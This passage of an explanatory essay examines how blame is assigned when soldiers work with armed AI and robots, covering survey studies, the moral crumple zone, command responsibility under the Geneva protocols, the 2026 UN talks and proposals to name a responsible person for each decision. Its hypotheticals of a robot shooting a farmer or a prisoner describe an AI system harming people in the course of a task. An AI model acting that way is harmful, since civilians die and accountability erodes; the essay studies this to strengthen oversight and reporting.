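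Only about 50 people read each version in each country, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between the teams in any one country. The average also doesn't show how the blame was divided. Woods and the general could both stand trial but the AI could not, and the general who sent it still got less blame than Woods did. Some of the blame that would have fallen on a human therefore fell on the AI. Kneer and Christen write at one point that people partly excused the commander who worked with a machine, but the ratings show that people blamed that commander more.

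In a 2022 laboratory experiment by Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl, decision-makers who had delegated a task to a machine escaped punishment more easily than those who had delegated it to a person. Kneer and Christen consider this consistent with their own result, because the general who sent the AI got less blame than a human pilot. But Feier's team compared people who delegated to machines with people who delegated to humans, and on that comparison Kneer and Christen's result points the other way. In their study, the general had given a lawful order that the human pilot chose to ignore, so people had an obvious culprit other than the general. Calling a general responsible on a questionnaire is also different from imposing a punishment.

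### Blame for holding fire

Armies also blame soldiers for refusing to shoot, and this blame matters more for restraint. *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, reports three online studies based on the plot of the film *Eye in the Sky*. Commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists who are about to carry out a suicide bombing, but a child has entered the blast zone. The drone's human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then either launches the missile or cancels the strike.

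In the first study, with 720 participants, 26 per cent thought the human pilot was wrong to cancel and 15 per cent thought the pilot was wrong to launch. The pattern reversed for the machines, with 20 per cent objecting when they cancelled and 28 per cent when they launched. Blame ratings showed a similar, fairly small difference. A second study of 549 people found this difference again between the pilot and the AI.

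Different expectations of humans and machines did not explain this. When Malle and colleagues asked what each should do, between 80 and 83 per cent favoured launching in every case. The researchers thought people saw the pilot as part of a chain of command, so launching looked like following orders and cancelling like defying them. In a third study, they told some participants that the commanders had left the decision entirely to the pilot. The extra blame for cancelling then fell from more than 20 points to 8.5 on a 100-point scale, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

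The studies left out everyone who rejected the idea of a machine as a moral decision-maker. In the first study, that was 29 per cent of those who read about the AI and 51 per cent of those who read about the drone. The remaining participants were civilians judging a story in which most people wanted the missile launched. But the pattern suggests that commanders could make restraint easier by telling soldiers explicitly that they may call off an approved strike. It also suggests that a machine could call one off and be blamed less. Malle and colleagues did not test whether a soldier who obeyed the machine's warning would escape blame too.

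### The moral crumple zone

Whereas Sparrow worried that nobody would be responsible, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that the wrong person would be held responsible. In a 2019 article, she used the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame for a system's failure and so protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors and the crew lost control. In both cases, much of the public blame went to the operators, although the system's design had helped put them in a situation they misunderstood.

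Devitt's main example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car struck in Arizona in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car's software repeatedly reclassified her and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who was supposed to watch the road, was looking at a phone. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each car from two people to one, removing someone who might have kept the operator attentive.

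Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Devitt's statement that a judge found the operator solely liable is therefore not quite accurate. The operator was at fault, so a person in a moral crumple zone need not be innocent. The problem is that blame stops with the operator, although research since the Second World War has shown that people's attention wanders when they watch a machine that rarely fails.

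Devitt applies the idea to soldiers who work with AI. Alongside the "bad apples" who murder and the "mad apples" who have lost control of themselves, Devitt describes "cooked apples". These are decent soldiers whose armies put them in a position where they can't decide well, and who then get the blame or blame themselves. They might have too little time, misleading information or no real power over a system they had learned to trust. Devitt expects some of them to suffer moral injury.

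Devitt's military precedent is the October 2015 attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in which an American gunship killed 42 people. The US military punished 12 of the 16 personnel involved, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command, but brought no criminal charges. Devitt argues that nobody at higher levels took responsibility for the systems that had led to the attack, and the charity never learned who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible. But the military punished a general as well as the aircrew and the special forces team on the ground, so the blame did not stop at the people closest to the attack. The case shows how an investigation can end without a clear answer about who was responsible, but it is weak evidence of what happens when software makes the mistake, because the crew chose to fire, not an AI.

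### What the fear of blame would do to reporting

Every robot in a squad has an operator. If soldiers expect the operator to be blamed for the robot's mistakes, peer loyalty will discourage them from reporting the robot, just as it discourages them from reporting a comrade. Otherwise, they should find it easier to report a robot than a comrade, since a report can't harm a robot's career or upset its friends.

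Suppose three soldiers see a robot shoot a farmer, and each has a 36 per cent chance of reporting it, the willingness to report that Warner and colleagues found before the training. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 74 per cent. If one of them operates the robot and keeps quiet out of fear, that chance falls to 59 per cent. If the other two want to protect the operator and their chances fall to 20 per cent each, the overall chance falls to 36 per cent. Nobody has measured these effects in a mixed unit.

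Machines may also give guilty soldiers an excuse. A soldier who told a robot to fire on a prisoner can say that it misread the man's movements, and Kneer and Christen's results suggest that many people would be willing to blame the machine at least in part.

Records could help in both situations, depending on what they contain. According to Devitt, the software company Palantir advertised that its AI platform for defence would keep a secure digital record of what operators and the AI do, but its public materials did not explain how operators could check what the AI told them. A record showing only that a corporal pressed "approve" would make the corporal easier to scapegoat. To help, a record would also need to show what was on the screen, how long the corporal had to decide and what alternatives the system offered.

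American pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. An army could offer similar protection to operators who report that a robot nearly fired on a civilian, or that they approved a target without understanding why the system chose it. It could not reasonably promise immunity for an unlawful killing, but it would learn about near misses, which are probably more common than deaths and give engineers a chance to fix faults before someone is killed.

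### What commanders must do

Article 87 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to make their commanders prevent breaches by people under their control and, where necessary, suppress them and report them to the competent authorities. Commanders who know that their subordinates have committed a breach, or are about to, must take steps to stop it and, where appropriate, start disciplinary or criminal proceedings.

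Under Article 86, a subordinate's crime does not excuse superiors who knew about it, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it. The United States has signed the protocol but never ratified it, though it has enforced command responsibility itself. In 1945 an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to control troops who had committed atrocities in the Philippines.

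Machines that record everything could extend what commanders are legally expected to know. In the Čelebići case of 2001, appeal judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a superior could have reason to know of crimes if information about them was available, even if the superior had not read it. A commander whose robots had sent back flagged footage of a beating would have trouble claiming ignorance. It is less clear whether the same would apply to a few seconds hidden in thousands of hours of unflagged video.

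The rule fits less well when a machine does the killing. Article 86 concerns breaches by subordinates, and a robot cannot commit a crime. If no human committed a breach, the commander would have to answer directly for the attack, for example for failing to take legally required precautions to spare civilians. According to Devitt, a legal analysis by Miller in 2020 therefore tied the necessary degree of human control to commanders' existing duty to prevent violations. Commanders must understand what a weapon can and can't do, limit where and for how long it operates, and supervise it more closely where there are many civilians.

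*Command responsibility in military AI contexts* (2024), by the philosopher Ann-Katrien Oimann and the psychologist Adriana Salatino, examines how well this solution works in practice. One difficulty is that future officers in Salatino's experiments in Belgium felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI helped them, though feeling this way would not reduce their legal responsibility.

A Pentagon directive on the law of war, reissued in 2020, requires military personnel, civilian employees and contractors to report every "reportable incident" up the chain of command. They can also report incidents to the military police, a military lawyer or an inspector general. A reportable incident is one that a commander or other responsible official determines, based on credible information, may involve a war crime or another violation of the law of war. The commander must then pass the report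 up immediately.

This definition fits a soldier who shoots a prisoner better than it fits a robot that does the same. A platoon may sincerely see the robot's act as a malfunction and send the robot for repair instead of reporting the killing. An army could prevent this by requiring units to report any death that a machine causes without a specific human decision to fire, whether or not anyone suspects a crime.

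### The talks in Geneva

A week of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without new rules, though countries agreed to keep talking for two more years. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted negotiations to start in 2026.

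The talks take place under a treaty on conventional weapons that 128 countries have ratified, and any one of them can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened overnight. The proposed binding "protocol" became "an instrument". Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", which by 3.30 in the morning had been replaced with "elaborate", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The final text leaves open whether the result will be binding. Løvold, who writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States, whereas Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names only Russia as having blocked formal negotiations.

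Existing law, including the duties of commanders, still applies in the meantime. But soldiers lack an international standard for how much control a human must have before it is fair to hold that person responsible for what the machine does. Each army will have to decide this for itself until at least 2028.

### A named person for each decision

Van Diggelen and colleagues, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, propose that armies settle the question when they design the team. Humans would make every moral decision, meaning any decision that affects human values such as life, safety or privacy. A machine could carry out a moral decision that a human has already made, as a guided torpedo does after launch, or a naval mine does when it is set to explode on detecting a certain type of ship. The boundary is less clear when a vessel is told to destroy any "threat", because it has to interpret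 the word.

The researchers describe several ways for humans and machines to divide the work. A human can set limits in advance, such as forbidding a drone to fly low over civilians. A human can also watch the machine and take over when a moral question comes up, or the machine can recognise such a question and hand it over. The researchers recommend combining advance and on-the-spot decisions, because people have more time to think beforehand but more information in the moment. They warn that handing a decision to a human who has too little time or information creates a moral crumple zone.

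Applied to an armed robot that searches houses with a squad, their approach might produce the following division.

| Decision | When | Who answers for it | What that person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the software is reliable enough to use | Before deployment | The official who approved it | Test results from similar places |
| Where the robot may go, and whether it may go there armed | Before the mission | The company commander | Recent information about civilians |
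| Whether to fire at a person the robot has found | On the spot | The squad leader | Live video, time and permission to refuse |
| Whether to keep using the robot after a mistake | Afterwards | The platoon leader | The recording and authority to withdraw it |

Naming a person as responsible is not enough if that person has no real choice. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 274 people supervised a delivery drone. Those the system left with only one option felt less responsible for a crash than those who could choose between two or more. A squad leader who can only approve what the robot proposes is in much the same position as the people with one option.

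Soldiers have tried this approach only in virtual reality, where Van Diggelen and colleagues invited eight of them to search a fictional town with an unarmed, dog-shaped robot after an explosion. Some considered human control important but didn't want to approve the robot's every step. They felt less in control when they couldn't tell what it was doing out of sight, and said people should remain responsible. The trial was an early design exercise without a comparison group, so it can't show whether a clear division of decisions changes behaviour. It does suggest that soldiers will resist a system that secures accountability by asking for their approval too often.

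Making one person responsible for each decision could also weaken the unit's shared duty. If the squad leader answers for the robot's shots, a private who sees it turn towards a child may assume the squad leader has seen it too. An army could guard against this by letting anyone in the squad stop the robot without permission, and by not punishing those who stop it by mistake. The squad leader would still answer for each decision to fire, and anyone else who watched and did nothing would answer for that.
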